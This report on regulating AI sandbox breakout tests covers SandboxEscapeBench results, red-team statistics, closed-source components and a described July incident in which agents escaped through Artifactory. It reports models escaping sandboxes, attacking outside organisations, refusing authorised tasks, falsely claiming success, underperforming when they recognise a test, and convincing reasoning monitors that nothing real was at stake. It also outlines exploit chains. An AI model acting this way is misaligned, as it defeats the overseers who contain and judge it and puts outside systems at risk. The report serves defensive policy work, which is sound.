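Sealing a dangerous test off from the internet helps only if the barrier holds, and the most direct way to find out is to attack it. A law that required "breakout tests" could mean either of two kinds of test. An escape benchmark measures a model by counting how often it gets out of standard sandboxes with known faults. A barrier test checks one particular sandbox, usually the one a developer works with, by having skilled attackers try to get out of it.

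*AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) makes the same distinction between an agent's skill at exploiting a flaw and the properties of the sandbox, which determine how many flaws there are and how easily an attacker can reach them. A high score on an escape benchmark means that the developer needs a strong sandbox, but doesn't show whether the present one is strong enough. A barrier test with no breaches may mean that the sandbox is sound or that the attackers weren't skilled enough to break it.

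### Measuring a model: SandboxEscapeBench

AISI published SandboxEscapeBench in March 2026. In each of its 18 scenarios, the researchers put a known weakness into a container, give the model a command line, and tell it to get out without revealing the weakness. Four scenarios concern the software that manages groups of containers, eight concern the software that runs each container, and six concern the kernel. One security expert graded the difficulty of the scenarios on a five-level scale, and two others, grading independently, never differed from the first by more than two levels.

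| Level | Scenarios | What an escape takes | Expert's estimated time | Success of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Spotting an obvious misconfiguration | Under 10 minutes | Nearly every run |
| 2 | 3 | A well-known technique | 10 to 30 minutes | Nearly every run |
| 3 | 7 | Knowledge of a specific flaw, or several steps | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 40 per cent |
| 4 | 2 | Research into a complex flaw | 30 minutes to 1 hour | None |
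| 5 | 3 | Deep knowledge of the system | 1 to 2 hours | None |

Marchand and colleagues first tested nine models, giving each five attempts at every scenario. Each attempt was limited to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. GPT-5 got out in 50 per cent of its attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49 per cent. Smaller models got out much less often, with 18 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 16 per cent for the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B.

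A model may score low because it refuses or stops early, which a regulator could mistake for a lack of skill. GPT-5.2 scored only 27 per cent, well below the older GPT-5, but in 92 per cent of its failed runs it stopped before its budget ran out. In about 46 per cent of all its runs it refused at some point, typically until someone gave it authorisation.

Computing budgets had a large effect on success. Each doubling of the token budget raised success by roughly the same amount. Many runs cost only about a dollar. Marchand and colleagues warn that failure at one budget doesn't rule out success at a larger one, since a single scenario may suddenly become solvable after a long period without progress.

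Newer models beat these results within two months. The researchers tested four of them with 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the original budget. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every scenario at least once in five tries, including the hardest. It failed in 14 of its 90 runs, and in all 14 the sandbox had stopped working, typically because the model's own attack had crashed it. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 each failed in about a third of their runs. Some of the improvement comes from the larger budget, so the results don't show exactly how much the models themselves had improved.

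The public benchmark is therefore too easy to rank the strongest models, and the update doesn't cover the models that attacked outsiders in July. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* mentions a private set of scenarios, which could still be useful. The public set tests only ordinary containers, and *AI Code Sandboxes* found no equivalent benchmark for stronger types of sandbox, such as slimmed-down virtual machines.

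The unintended solutions may be the benchmark's most useful finding for sandbox designers. During development, the researchers discovered four routes they hadn't planned. Two used default login details, and two used a different kernel flaw from the one the scenario was meant to test. Security specialists building an escape test left these openings, so a busy product team will probably leave some too.

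### Attacking one particular sandbox

In a barrier test, the developer builds a copy of its sandbox with the same software, settings and permitted paths, but dummy credentials. Attackers start with whatever access an agent would have, and win if they read a marked file or contact a marked server outside. The attackers can be people, AI models or a fixed set of scripts, which is the weakest option.

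*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026) reports on seven successive versions of a sandbox for coding agents. Every version passed all its scripted attacks, which increased from 52 for the first version to 200 for the last. Yet the first three versions had nine serious faults, eight found by independent attackers and one by the builders. All nine were in what the host machine shared with the container, such as files that the agent had written and the host later processed, rather than in the container's own isolation.

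One of the nine closely resembles OpenAI's problem with its package mirror. The server that ran the model could fetch any web address that appeared in a request, so an agent without a network connection could have used the server to go online. The scripts missed this because nobody had thought to write one that checked for it.

The attackers found no serious fault in the last four versions. But this was a small project by a single author, AI agents did most of the building and attacking, and no human reviewed the findings. The tests also excluded attacks on the kernel. These results are good evidence that scripts miss things, but much weaker evidence that the final version is secure.

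Some tests also cover the software around the sandbox. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes SandboxEval, which checks an evaluation system for data leaks, unauthorised file changes and unwanted network access. A barrier test should include the surrounding software, since OpenAI's agents got out through a supporting service.

### Keeping the test itself safe

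A breakout test with a capable attacker needs a second barrier in case the attacker gets past the first. SandboxEscapeBench runs each container inside a virtual machine, which serves as the second barrier and also holds the marked file.

This protects AISI's computers better than it protects other people's. The containers in SandboxEscapeBench have internet access, so a model could attack an outsider without escaping. The researchers report no such attack, but a mandatory test should close that connection, because its purpose is to provoke a model into breaking rules.

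The outer barrier can fail too. Of the 75 crashes that Marchand and colleagues identified in the longer runs, 18 brought down the virtual machine itself. These crashes weren't escapes, but they show that attacks on the inner layer can damage the outer one. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) notes that agents have already found new bugs in virtual machines, though its own design assumes that defenders will patch them. If the sandbox under test is itself a virtual machine, the outer barrier has to be something different, such as a separate physical computer with no network connection.

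*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) states that a test environment must be more secure than its target. Otherwise, an agent may find it easier to attack the environment than to do the task.

### What a clean result proves

If an attacker makes n independent attempts to break out, each with the same chance p of success, the chance of seeing no escapes is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5 per cent and solving for p gives the highest success rate that is still plausible after a test with no escapes. That rate is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

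After 100 runs without an escape, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the escape rate is below about 3 per cent. A sandbox with a true rate of 0.1 per cent would pass a 100-run test nine times out of ten, but about ten agents would escape in every 10,000 runs, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July.

| Clean runs | Highest plausible escape rate (95 per cent confidence) | Chance of missing a fault that shows in 1 run in 1,000 | Chance of missing a fault that shows in 3 runs in 141,000 |
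|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 per cent | 90 per cent | 99.8 per cent |
| 1,000 | 0.3 per cent | 37 per cent | 98 per cent |
| 10,000 | 0.03 per cent | Under 0.01 per cent | 81 per cent |
| 141,000 | 0.002 per cent | Practically zero | 5 per cent |

The last column uses the rate from Anthropic's search, which found three incidents in 141,006 test runs. If a fault appears that rarely, a 1,000-run test has about a 2 per cent chance of encountering it. A 95 per cent chance would require about 141,000 runs, as many as Anthropic searched. The rate is only an illustration, because the incidents were attacks on real organisations over a connection left open by mistake, not breakouts from a working sandbox. The three incidents involved six runs, so counting runs instead of incidents would double the 1,000-run test's chance to about 4 per cent.

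Testing is still useful despite these calculations. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) does similar calculations for tests of harmful answers from AI models and argues that critics have gone too far. If a failure occurs in 1 per cent of runs, a test of 299 runs has only a 5 per cent chance of missing it. If it occurs once in 100,000 runs, the chance of missing it is still 37 per cent after 100,000 runs. For failures that rare, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead of ever larger tests.

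A sandbox test with no escapes is good evidence against faults that an attacker nearly always exploits, such as the misconfigurations on the first two levels of SandboxEscapeBench, but only weak evidence against an obscure flaw that one agent in 50,000 might find. Removing a permitted path or adding a second barrier protects against such flaws better than running the test another thousand times.

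A clean result is also reliable only if someone would have noticed any escape. Anthropic's first search, for example, missed an incident. A marked file or server makes a missed escape less likely, but only on routes that lead to it.

### Why a thousand runs are not a thousand trials

The rule of three assumes that attempts are independent, but breakout attempts rarely are. A thousand runs by one model against one sandbox tend to repeat the same ideas, so if the first misses a flaw, the rest probably will too. A rough statistical correction is to divide the number of runs, n, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand runs are equivalent to about 294 independent ones, and the highest plausible escape rate rises from 0.3 to 1 per cent.

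Learning makes the problem worse, because a skilled attacker uses the result of each attempt to choose the next. Kaur therefore counts a whole campaign as one trial, even if it includes a hundred attempts. A second trial has to start again with different people or a fresh copy of the model, and with no notes from the first. Counting every attempt separately makes a test look far stronger than it is, so a developer that wants to pass has a strong incentive to count that way.

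In OpenAI's July tests, the chance of success could change quickly because about 1,200 agents shared a message board. If one agent posted a working method, the others no longer had to discover it, so their work was closer to one long attack than to 1,200 short ones. Marchand and colleagues measured something similar by telling models which flaw a container had. This roughly doubled Claude Opus 4.5's success on hard scenarios but made little difference to GPT-5.

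A breakout test result can also become outdated when the model or the sandbox changes. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and announced Mythos Preview less than five months later. If Opus 4.5 had failed to break out of a sandbox, that would have been almost no evidence about whether Mythos Preview could. The sandbox changes whenever someone updates a component or opens a connection.

### How good was the attacker?

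The quality of the attacker often matters more than the number of runs. Kaur expresses this with two probabilities, which can be adapted to a sandbox. q₁ is the chance that the attacker gets out if the sandbox has a serious flaw, and q₀ is the chance that the test reports an escape if the sandbox has no serious flaw. A clean result multiplies the odds of a serious flaw by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

An inspector might start out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance of a serious flaw. In one of Kaur's illustrations, q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, so a clean result divides the odds of a flaw by nine and lowers the inspector's estimate to 10 per cent. A weak attacker with a q₁ of 0.2 and no false alarms would lower it only to 44 per cent, though in both cases the developer could truthfully say that a red team had failed to break out.

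Testers can estimate q₁ with a positive control, in which they plant known flaws in a copy of the sandbox and count how many the attacker finds. Kaur says AI laboratories routinely build such controls for other tests but almost never report the results. Without those results, nobody can tell how much evidence a clean test provides that the sandbox is secure.

An escape benchmark can help show whether a model is skilled enough for its failure in a barrier test to count as evidence that the barrier works. Mythos Preview exploited the planted flaws in SandboxEscapeBench in 84 per cent of its runs, so its failure to escape from an ordinary container would be some evidence that the container is secure, while GPT-OSS-120B's failure would be very little. But planted flaws are usually already known, and a model that finds them reliably may still miss a zero-day like the one OpenAI's agents found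 in Artifactory.

### Models that recognise a test

An AI attacker might also fail on purpose. Seth and Sankarapu argue more generally in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) that tests of behaviour can show that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks a hidden goal. A model that conceals the goal during the test leaves the same record as one that never had it.

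This objection is weaker for containment than for claims about a model's motives, because a sandbox has no motives and can't behave better when someone is watching. If human attackers fail to get out, the result is limited by their skill and time, not by deception from the sandbox. The objection applies fully when the attacker is an AI, since the sandbox will also pass the test if the model could escape but chooses not to.

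Kaur cites research showing that models can deliberately underperform when they detect an evaluation. Running the test more times won't solve this, because a model that holds back whenever it recognises a test could do so in every run.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In Anthropic's copy of the Mythos 5 case, the newer Claude models attacked only after calling it a simulation, so nobody knows how they would treat a real target. Anthropic admits that its checks before release gave no warning of misconduct this severe. It had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed realistic and artificial signs and had no solution within the exercise's limits. It has since added such exercises, along with tasks that a model can complete only by probing or breaking the sandbox's boundary.

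Those new tests measure whether a model tries to break out on its own, while a breakout test instructs it to. Both are useful, but a containment rule should depend on the breakout test, because containment has to work even if the model tries to escape. Breakout tests are also easier to interpret, because testers don't need to disguise them. Testers only need to make sure that the attacker is really trying. They can plant flaws and check whether the attacker exploits them, although a capable model might exploit those and conceal a new one. Using human attackers and models from several developers is a better check, because they are unlikely to all hold back in the same way.

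The supervisors should also be careful with AI monitors that read a model's reasoning. Anthropic found that its new monitors of this kind would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning convinced them that nothing real was at stake. A log of network connections doesn't have this weakness, because the model's reasoning doesn't affect what it records.

Seth and Sankarapu's remedy is to add evidence from inside the model, such as simple classifiers that detect deception in its internal activity. They accept that these methods are immature and propose a voluntary trial. They also answer the objection that aviation and medicine manage well with tests of behaviour and structured safety arguments. They argue that aircraft and medical devices, unlike the most capable AI models, fail in comparatively well-understood ways within physical limits.

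A developer can also combine a breakout test with evidence that doesn't depend on an attacker. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) criticises Google DeepMind for resting a safety argument almost entirely on behavioural tests without explaining why they were enough. Traditional safety engineering also uses formal analysis, operating experience and design review. These are easier to apply to a sandbox than to a model, because engineers can list a sandbox's connections and privileges and inspect each one.

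### Is a failed test worth more than a pass?

Supporters of breakout tests can reply that a failure proves a lot, even if a pass does not. One real escape, however few runs it took, shows that the sandbox has a hole, which the developer can then close. Nguyen's nine faults are an example. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly describes red teams as effective at finding vulnerabilities, even though they sometimes miss them.

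Kaur adds the qualification that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure when the question is how often something goes wrong. For instance, if the suspected failure rate is 1 per cent, a clean result in 520 trials is 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure, because about five failures would have been expected. When failures are expected to be rare, a single failure can be the stronger evidence.

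Whether a hole exists usually matters more for containment than how often agents find it, because one discovery can let out every agent that learns of it. The supporters are right on that question, but the escape must be real and repeatable. DeepSeek-R1 falsely claimed success in 87 per cent of its failed runs on SandboxEscapeBench, and only the contents of the marked file showed that those claims were false.

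A failure also achieves little if the developer resumes testing too soon, as OpenAI did in July after its agents had taken over Artifactory.

### What a mandate should specify

A clause that took these problems into account might read as follows (this is an illustration, like the specimen clauses earlier):

"Before it tests a frontier model without the model's usual safeguards, a frontier developer shall have an independent red team attack a copy of the sandbox. The red team shall use both people and the most capable models available to the developer, with at least the computing budget and number of agents planned for the test. The developer shall repeat the attack every six months and after any significant change. If the red team gets out, the developer shall stop using the sandbox for such tests until it has repaired the fault and the repaired sandbox has withstood a new attack."

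The attackers should be independent, because a developer that chooses its own can choose weak ones. Financial regulators already require some banks to undergo attacks by skilled testers. The regulator could set a minimum level of skill by requiring the red team to find a certain share of planted flaws before the test. Seth and Sankarapu suggest something similar for their trial, where an independent body sets a minimum that the developer and the tester can't lower by contract. The attackers should also be free to adapt. *CART* (2026) reports that adaptive testing found higher failure rates than fixed tests for every AI model that had results from both. It studied models' behaviour, not sandboxes, but Nguyen's experience with scripts was much the same.

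Using the newest model in a breakout test is difficult because the developer has to contain it before knowing whether the sandbox can. It is sensible to have people and older models try to escape first. The new model should take part only after they have failed, and only behind an outer barrier on separate, disconnected hardware.

A red-team exercise that uses less computing power than the real test is weak evidence about the real test. The number of tokens, the number of agents and whether the agents can communicate all matter. OpenAI's agents were more likely to probe their sandboxes the longer they worked, and did the most damage as a group. The *Singapore Consensus* calls red-teaming particularly difficult when several agents are involved, which is a good reason to require it for groups of agents. Computing costs shouldn't be prohibitive. At a dollar each, a thousand of the shorter SandboxEscapeBench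 runs would cost about $1,000, and runs 40 times as long might cost tens of dollars each. Skilled people and separate hardware would probably cost more than the computing.

**Frequency and retests.** A fixed interval is only a backstop, since a yearly test could easily have missed the change from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview. The law should therefore say what counts as a significant change:

- a more capable model, or a much larger budget or number of agents;
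- a new component or permitted path in the sandbox;
- a newly published flaw in software that the barrier depends on;
- an actual escape, or a serious attempt at one.

The last of these would have applied to OpenAI in July, when its agents exploited a new flaw to get online within about a day of the restart. If the same agents had first spent a few days attacking under supervision, behind a second barrier, they would have had a good chance of exposing that flaw before it did any harm. A few isolated agents would have had a much smaller chance, so the budget has to match the planned use.

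A developer whose sandbox fails a breakout test should have to stop using it, but shouldn't be fined because the red team succeeded. A fine would give developers a reason to hire attackers who find nothing. Penalties should apply to a developer that skips the test, hides the result or keeps using the failed sandbox. The pause can be limited to the dangerous tests that use that sandbox. If the fault is in a commercial product, the developer should also have to tell the maker, since other companies may rely on the same software.

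The regulator would need a report on the test to judge a pass. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends disclosing attack budgets, keeping records for each version of a model and giving outsiders access where feasible. A breakout test report should also give the number of separate campaigns, the share of planted flaws found and any attempt in which a model refused or gave up. The methods can stay confidential until the developer repairs the faults.

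Seth and Sankarapu want legal texts to state what a red team's result can establish, so that nobody treats it as proof of safety. A certificate for passing the test should therefore name the attacker, the budget and the version of the sandbox, and state that this attacker did not get out. If it called the sandbox "secure", a developer could cite it long after both the model and the sandbox had changed.

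## Should closed-source software be kept out of AI test environments?

A law could bar developers from using closed-source components in the sandboxes where they test AI systems. No bill, statute or official standard appears to contain such a rule, and none of the companies involved in the July escape seems to have asked for one. The nearest precedent is from 2017, when Babcock and colleagues advised engineers to publish the source code of their containers.

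The question arose because OpenAI's agents broke through a package proxy, JFrog's Artifactory. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) describes the proxy as closed-source and adds that its code was never in the agents' training data. GitLab competes with JFrog, but its blog post doesn't recommend excluding closed software. It advises operators to block functions that a test doesn't need, limit the addresses the proxy can contact, monitor it, and treat it as if it were exposed to the open internet.

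### Is Artifactory closed-source?

Artifactory is probably closed-source, at least in the sense that JFrog doesn't publish its current code. NetSPI, a security-testing firm that found several flaws in Artifactory, reports that JFrog ships much of the server as compiled Java. Its researchers had to decompile the program, which means using software to turn it back into something like the original code. The edition they examined is labelled "Artifactory OSS", and OSS normally stands for open-source software. However, the label doesn't prove that the current code is public, and the need to decompile suggests that it isn't. OpenAI's technical report doesn't specify the edition or its licence.

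GitLab's statement about training data is harder to check, because GitLab doesn't explain how it knows what OpenAI's models learned from. The statement may also matter less than it seems, because the internal research model had practised on the running product even if it had never read the code. OpenAI says it trained the model during the weeks when agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route to the internet.

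Artifactory also took longer to break into than GitLab's account suggests. GitLab, which has a reason to make the break-in look easy, places it within roughly the first half hour of the test, though this may describe a single run. In May, agents first got online through Artifactory 18 days after their first known attempt. After engineers rebuilt the service on 6 July, three early attempts failed, and agents got through about 35 hours after those. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) says the full chain of events took 3 million GPU hours, equal to one AI chip running for about 340 years. That figure includes the attack on Hugging Face, so it doesn't measure the difficulty of breaking into Artifactory alone, and JFrog has a reason to make the break-in look difficult.

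The Artifactory case shows that keeping source code private is poor protection against capable agents, but not that an open-source package server would have stopped them.

### What was wrong with the code

The flaws better show what source access could have achieved. In June, agents took over Artifactory by exploiting how it handled access tokens. A token is a digital pass that lists what its holder may do, and the server signs it so that nobody can alter it undetected. An agent obtained a genuine refresh token, which entitles its holder to a new pass, and submitted it with a forged pass that claimed administrator rights. Artifactory should have rejected the forged pass because its signature was invalid, but it issued an administrator pass with a valid signature.

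A careful reader of the source code could plausibly have noticed the missing check. The same is true of a flaw that NetSPI found in a function for customers of Amazon's cloud. The function exchanges proof of an Amazon identity for an Artifactory token, and a filter checks that proof when a request arrives at a particular address. When NetSPI's researchers added a slash to the end of the address, the filter no longer matched it and skipped the check, but the function still accepted it. The function then issued a token for the built-in "anonymous" user, even where the operator had disabled anonymous access.

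With that token, an attacker could reach the "stash", a clipboard for search results that did not check whether the user was allowed to see the files placed in it. NetSPI combined these two bugs with two others to download any file from a production server without a password. All versions of the OSS and Enterprise editions were vulnerable when the firm found the flaws.

Although Artifactory is called closed-source, it also contains a lot of open code. The filter relied on Spring, an open-source framework, and the requests came through Tomcat, an open-source web server. Tomcat kept the extra slash, and Spring treated the addresses with and without it as different, but JFrog's own code behind them treated the two as the same. Publishing only the open libraries would not have revealed the mistake, because it lay in how JFrog had combined them.

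People found more flaws once they were looking. JFrog's advisories include one published on 12 August for a high-severity flaw that let a user with few privileges tamper with stored package information. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that attackers then began exploiting another flaw, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, which can give administrator rights to someone with no credentials. This could mean that closed-source code had hidden poor workmanship for years, or that people will find flaws in any large program that suddenly becomes famous. Only a comparison with an open-source rival under equal scrutiny would show which explanation is right, and the public accounts of the incident don't include one.

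### The case for open components

Supporters of limiting closed-source software could argue that public source code lets a regulator, an academic or a rival laboratory look for a missing check without asking the supplier. Source code also contains names, comments and tests that decompiling doesn't fully recover. Commercial licences often forbid decompiling, which stops law-abiding reviewers from doing it but wouldn't stop an escaped agent.

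The right to change the code may matter more than the right to read it. PentesterLab's *Ruby gadgets, an AI-found Artifactory hack, and the AI pipeline* (2026), a newsletter from a site that teaches security testing, describes a tool that Visa has released for finding and fixing flaws with AI. The tool's design assumes that flaws are becoming easy to find, so most of the effort now goes into checking and repairing them. Visa hasn't published accuracy figures, so this assumption is only an informed guess. If it is right, an operator who must wait for a supplier's fix is at a growing disadvantage.

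JFrog argues instead that customers should rely on fast repair by the supplier, and says OpenAI had a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. It doesn't specify the event. In OpenAI's timeline, agents held administrator rights for nine days before responders discovered this on 5 July, and the agents were online again through a different flaw less than two days after the rebuild. JFrog's security list also includes another flaw in versions 7.161.0 to 7.161.16, the release series in which the company had fixed the July problems. A supplier can therefore repair each reported flaw promptly and still leave a test environment exposed.

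JFrog also acknowledges that customers who run the software themselves get fixes more slowly than customers of its cloud service, which it patches centrally. A sealed test environment can't depend on a cloud service, so it will usually get fixes later.

With the source code, an operator could also remove functions it doesn't need. A package mirror for tests only needs to serve files. Yet the functions that agents or researchers exploited included an old way of renewing tokens, a login method for Amazon customers and a clipboard that JFrog had already marked as obsolete. On 13 July, agents also ran their own code on the server through a component that processes packages for the Ruby programming language. The server would not have needed that component for a test without Ruby packages.

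An operator can block such functions without the source code by putting a filter in front of the server. OpenAI did this in early July when it blocked the vulnerable addresses. But NetSPI's extra slash shows how a filter can fail when it parses an address differently from the program behind it. Deleting the functions is safer, but normally requires either the source code or a supplier willing to make a smaller version.

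Open code also allows reproducible builds, in which anyone can compile the published source code and get a file bit-for-bit identical to the one the supplier distributes. Without this check, reviewers might approve clean source code while the sandbox runs a program that someone tampered with during compilation. A closed supplier could let a trusted reviewer do the same check in private, but everyone else would have to trust the reviewer's findings.

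### Mathematical proof of small components

For a few components, engineers can go beyond inspecting the code and prove how it behaves. In 2009, researchers in Australia did this for seL4, a very small operating-system kernel. They wrote a precise description of what the kernel should do, then used a computer to check a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code always behave as described. If the proof's assumptions hold, whole classes of error are impossible, including the memory errors that attackers commonly use to take over a kernel. A breakout test can't rule out these errors because it tries only some of the attacks that someone might think of.

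The correctness proof for the seL4 kernel took about 20 person-years, including the development of tools and methods. Linux, the kernel in most sandboxes, has tens of millions of lines of code and changes constantly, so nobody could prove it correct in the same way. A developer could instead use seL4 as the layer that separates virtual machines and run Linux inside them. The software that imitates a computer for each virtual machine would still need its own proof or careful testing.

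At OpenAI, a correctly configured seL4 layer could have kept the agents that exploited the Linux flaw on 19 July inside their own virtual machine. It would not have stopped agents from getting online through Artifactory, because a proven kernel would have delivered their requests correctly. The proof covers only the kernel's own behaviour, not that of a package server running above it.

The original proof also assumed that the processor works as its makers describe and that some start-up and low-level code is correct. Closed-source software can have such a proof too. The seL4 kernel was proprietary when the researchers finished the proof, and its owners released the source code only in 2014. The release let outsiders rerun the proof, which is the main reason for a containment rule to favour an open kernel even when a closed one comes with a proof.

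### Open code fails too

The Linux kernel is among the most closely studied open-source programs in the world, yet it failed in the same environment as Artifactory. According to OpenAI, on 19 July its agents identified the kernel version on their machine, retrieved an existing attack for it, and adapted the attack to work there. Access to the source code had helped someone find and publish the flaw, but OpenAI had not yet protected that machine against it.

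The break-in at Hugging Face also involved open-source components. Agents exploited the way its servers used HDF5 (a format for scientific data), fsspec and Jinja.

Older cases show that a serious flaw can survive for years in public code. Log4j is an open-source library that Java programs use to write logs. The Log4Shell flaw, which became public in December 2021, meant that a short piece of text in a log entry could make Log4j load and run an attacker's code. The feature responsible had been in the public code since 2013. Anyone could have found the flaw during those eight years, but the library had few maintainers, and most companies that relied on it never examined it.

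A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years earning the trust of the maintainer of xz, an open-source compression tool, then hid a backdoor in it that could give an attacker access to computers through their remote-login service. In March 2024 the engineer Andres Freund noticed that logins were taking about half a second too long, and traced the delay to xz. He found the backdoor about five weeks after the first infected release, before most systems had installed it. Access to the code helped him investigate, but part of the attack was only in the packaged release, not in the public repository that reviewers would normally read. A reproducible build from the infected package would have matched the distributed program, because both would have contained the backdoor, but comparing the package with the repository would have exposed the difference.

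These cases are evidence against a rule that treats open code as safe. They are weaker evidence that closed code is at least as good, because a closed product can contain an eight-year-old flaw without anyone outside the supplier hearing about it.

Processors run closed firmware, which is software built into the device, and their makers don't publish the full designs. Intel's processors, for example, include a separate management controller that runs code customers can't read. The chips that run AI models also depend on closed firmware. A ban on every closed component would leave frontier developers with practically no computers to test on, so any workable rule needs to exempt hardware, even though all the software isolation depends on it.

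### What can AI models find without source code?

A traditional argument for closed code is that it slows attackers down. Two pieces of work on Artifactory suggest that this protection is weakening. NetSPI's researchers used Anthropic's Claude to map the decompiled program, follow chains of function calls and search for risky operations. They say Claude made the research much faster, although people directed the work.

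The other case took less human effort. PentesterLab relays a post from the Edra cybersecurity blog, whose author started with a prompt that another researcher had used to find flaws in WordPress, an open-source website program. The author replaced "WordPress" with "JFrog Artifactory" and gave OpenAI's Codex the decompiled code. Four hours later, Codex returned a complete chain of attacks that let someone without a password run commands on the server. Like NetSPI's attack, it began with a trailing slash.

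This is the closest to a direct comparison, because nearly the same instructions worked on an open program and a closed one. But it is a single success that PentesterLab reports second-hand, and people rarely publish attempts in which an agent finds nothing. It also doesn't show how much longer Codex took without the original source code.

Artifactory was also an easy case because it is written in Java. NetSPI explains that compiled Java keeps much of the program's structure, so the decompiled version usually preserves the calls between functions and the order of operations. Programs in languages such as C, which include most hypervisors and firmware, lose far more of their structure when compiled into machine instructions. In *Closed source also has similar problems*, a comment on the technology site LWN, nim-nim (2026) objected that finding flaws in closed programs takes more than pointing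 an AI agent at a disassembler, a tool that displays machine instructions in readable form. nim-nim also suggests that legal risk makes researchers quicker to announce attacks on open projects than on products whose makers have expensive lawyers. An anonymous comment is weak evidence, but the second point is a good reason not to compare the two kinds of software by counting published flaws.

A proper experiment would give the same models the same programs with and without source code, and would include programs in C as well as Java. Until someone runs one, capable models seem able to do serious work on some closed software already, though source code probably still makes the work easier.

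If models can attack closed programs, publishing a barrier's source code gives attackers less of an advantage than it used to. Defenders can use the same models, so they don't need public source code to find many of the flaws either. Anyone with a copy of Artifactory, permission to examine it and a few hours of a coding agent's time might have found a way in before OpenAI's agents did. A rule requiring someone to look for such flaws would address this more directly than a rule about licences.

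### One sandbox under different rules

Suppose a developer tests a model's hacking ability in a sandbox with the seven parts listed below. The package server fetches files from the internet, and the firewall is a commercial device. The developer wrote the control program, which passes the model's commands into the sandbox. A monitoring tool receives copies of the logs but cannot send anything back.

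The "minimal barrier" rule in the table would require the developer to remove every service, function and connection that the test doesn't need. In this example, the developer can load all the necessary packages beforehand.

| Part of the sandbox | Source code | Ban on all closed components | Ban at the boundary only | Minimal barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor and firmware | Closed | Removed | Removed, unless exempt | Stays |
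| Hypervisor and Linux kernel | Open | Stay | Stay | Stay, without unused functions |
| Container software | Open | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Package server | Closed | Removed | Removed | Replaced by a read-only disk |
| Firewall device | Closed | Removed | Removed | Removed, with the internet connection |
| Developer's own control program | Closed to outsiders | Removed, unless published | Removed, unless published | Stays, but only passes commands and results |
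| Monitoring tool | Closed | Removed | Stays | Stays |

The full ban removes five of the seven parts, including the control program, which the developer can read and repair whenever it likes. A rule meant to protect inspection and repair should therefore consider who can read and change the code, not just whether the public can see it. A licence check alone could also let through a component that only the supplier can legally repair, because some suppliers publish their code but forbid customers to alter it.

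If the ban covered only software at the boundary, developers could keep a closed-source monitoring tool, which may give them better detection than one they assemble themselves. They would still lose the closed-source firewall and package server. They could replace the server with an open-source one that fetches packages in the same way, but it would have the same internet connection and its own undiscovered flaws. In July, replacing Artifactory this way might have delayed the agents or made their work easier.

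A right to inspect source code in confidence would allow all seven parts to stay, provided the suppliers agreed. Independent reviewers would read the code on the supplier's premises, much as Illinois will let developers require auditors to read sensitive documents on site. The reviewers should also compile the code and compare the result with the installed program. The AI developer would have a legal duty to obtain the inspection right by contract or choose another product. A large laboratory has the bargaining power to obtain that right, but a small evaluation firm may not. The processor would again need an exemption.

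The weakness of this approach is that a few reviewers under a confidentiality agreement will miss things that a larger group might find, although Log4Shell, a vulnerability in the open-source library Log4j, shows that public code doesn't always get that wider review. With AI tools, reviewers could cover much more code than they could a few years ago.

A list of components with their version numbers would be cheaper and also wouldn't require removing any software. An inspector could check the list against newly published flaws, such as those in JFrog's advisories, which name the affected versions. Checking an up-to-date list could have revealed the Linux flaw before 19 July, but not the unknown flaws in Artifactory. Publishing the list would help attackers plan, so a confidential filing with the regulator seems better. Secrecy would achieve little against an agent already inside the sandbox,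 though, since OpenAI's agents found out their kernel version for themselves.

The minimal barrier would have helped most in July. A read-only disk has no administrator account to take over and no way to fetch a web page. The rule doesn't depend on any product's licence, and it reduces the code reviewers have to read or engineers have to prove correct. It is somewhat less convenient, and an inspector needs enough technical knowledge to challenge a developer who claims to need everything.

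It could be combined with a limited form of source access. An illustrative clause might read:

"A frontier developer shall remove from the boundary of a high-risk test environment every service, function and connection that the test does not need. An independent reviewer shall have access to the source code of the remaining software, in confidence if the supplier requires it. If the developer learns of a serious flaw in that software, it shall suspend the tests until it has repaired the flaw or removed the affected part."

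The last sentence gives the developer a reason to prefer software it can repair itself, without banning software it can't. Developers could keep using a supplier that fixes flaws within hours, but a slow supplier would hold up their tests. The clause covers only software, so it excludes processors, but its drafter would have to say whether firmware counts as software. If it doesn't, the developer will need protection that works even when the firmware is faulty, which for the most dangerous tests means an air gap.

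## What standards and precedents could a containment rule build on?

A clause about "high-risk test environments" and "serious flaws" means little until someone turns those terms into settings that an engineer can apply and an inspector can check. Legislators usually put the duty and the penalty in the law and refer to a technical standard for these details.

### How a law refers to a standard

A law can make one edition of a standard compulsory. US nuclear regulations do this with parts of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' code for boilers and pressure vessels. This makes clear which text applies, but the regulator has to amend its rules to adopt a newer edition.

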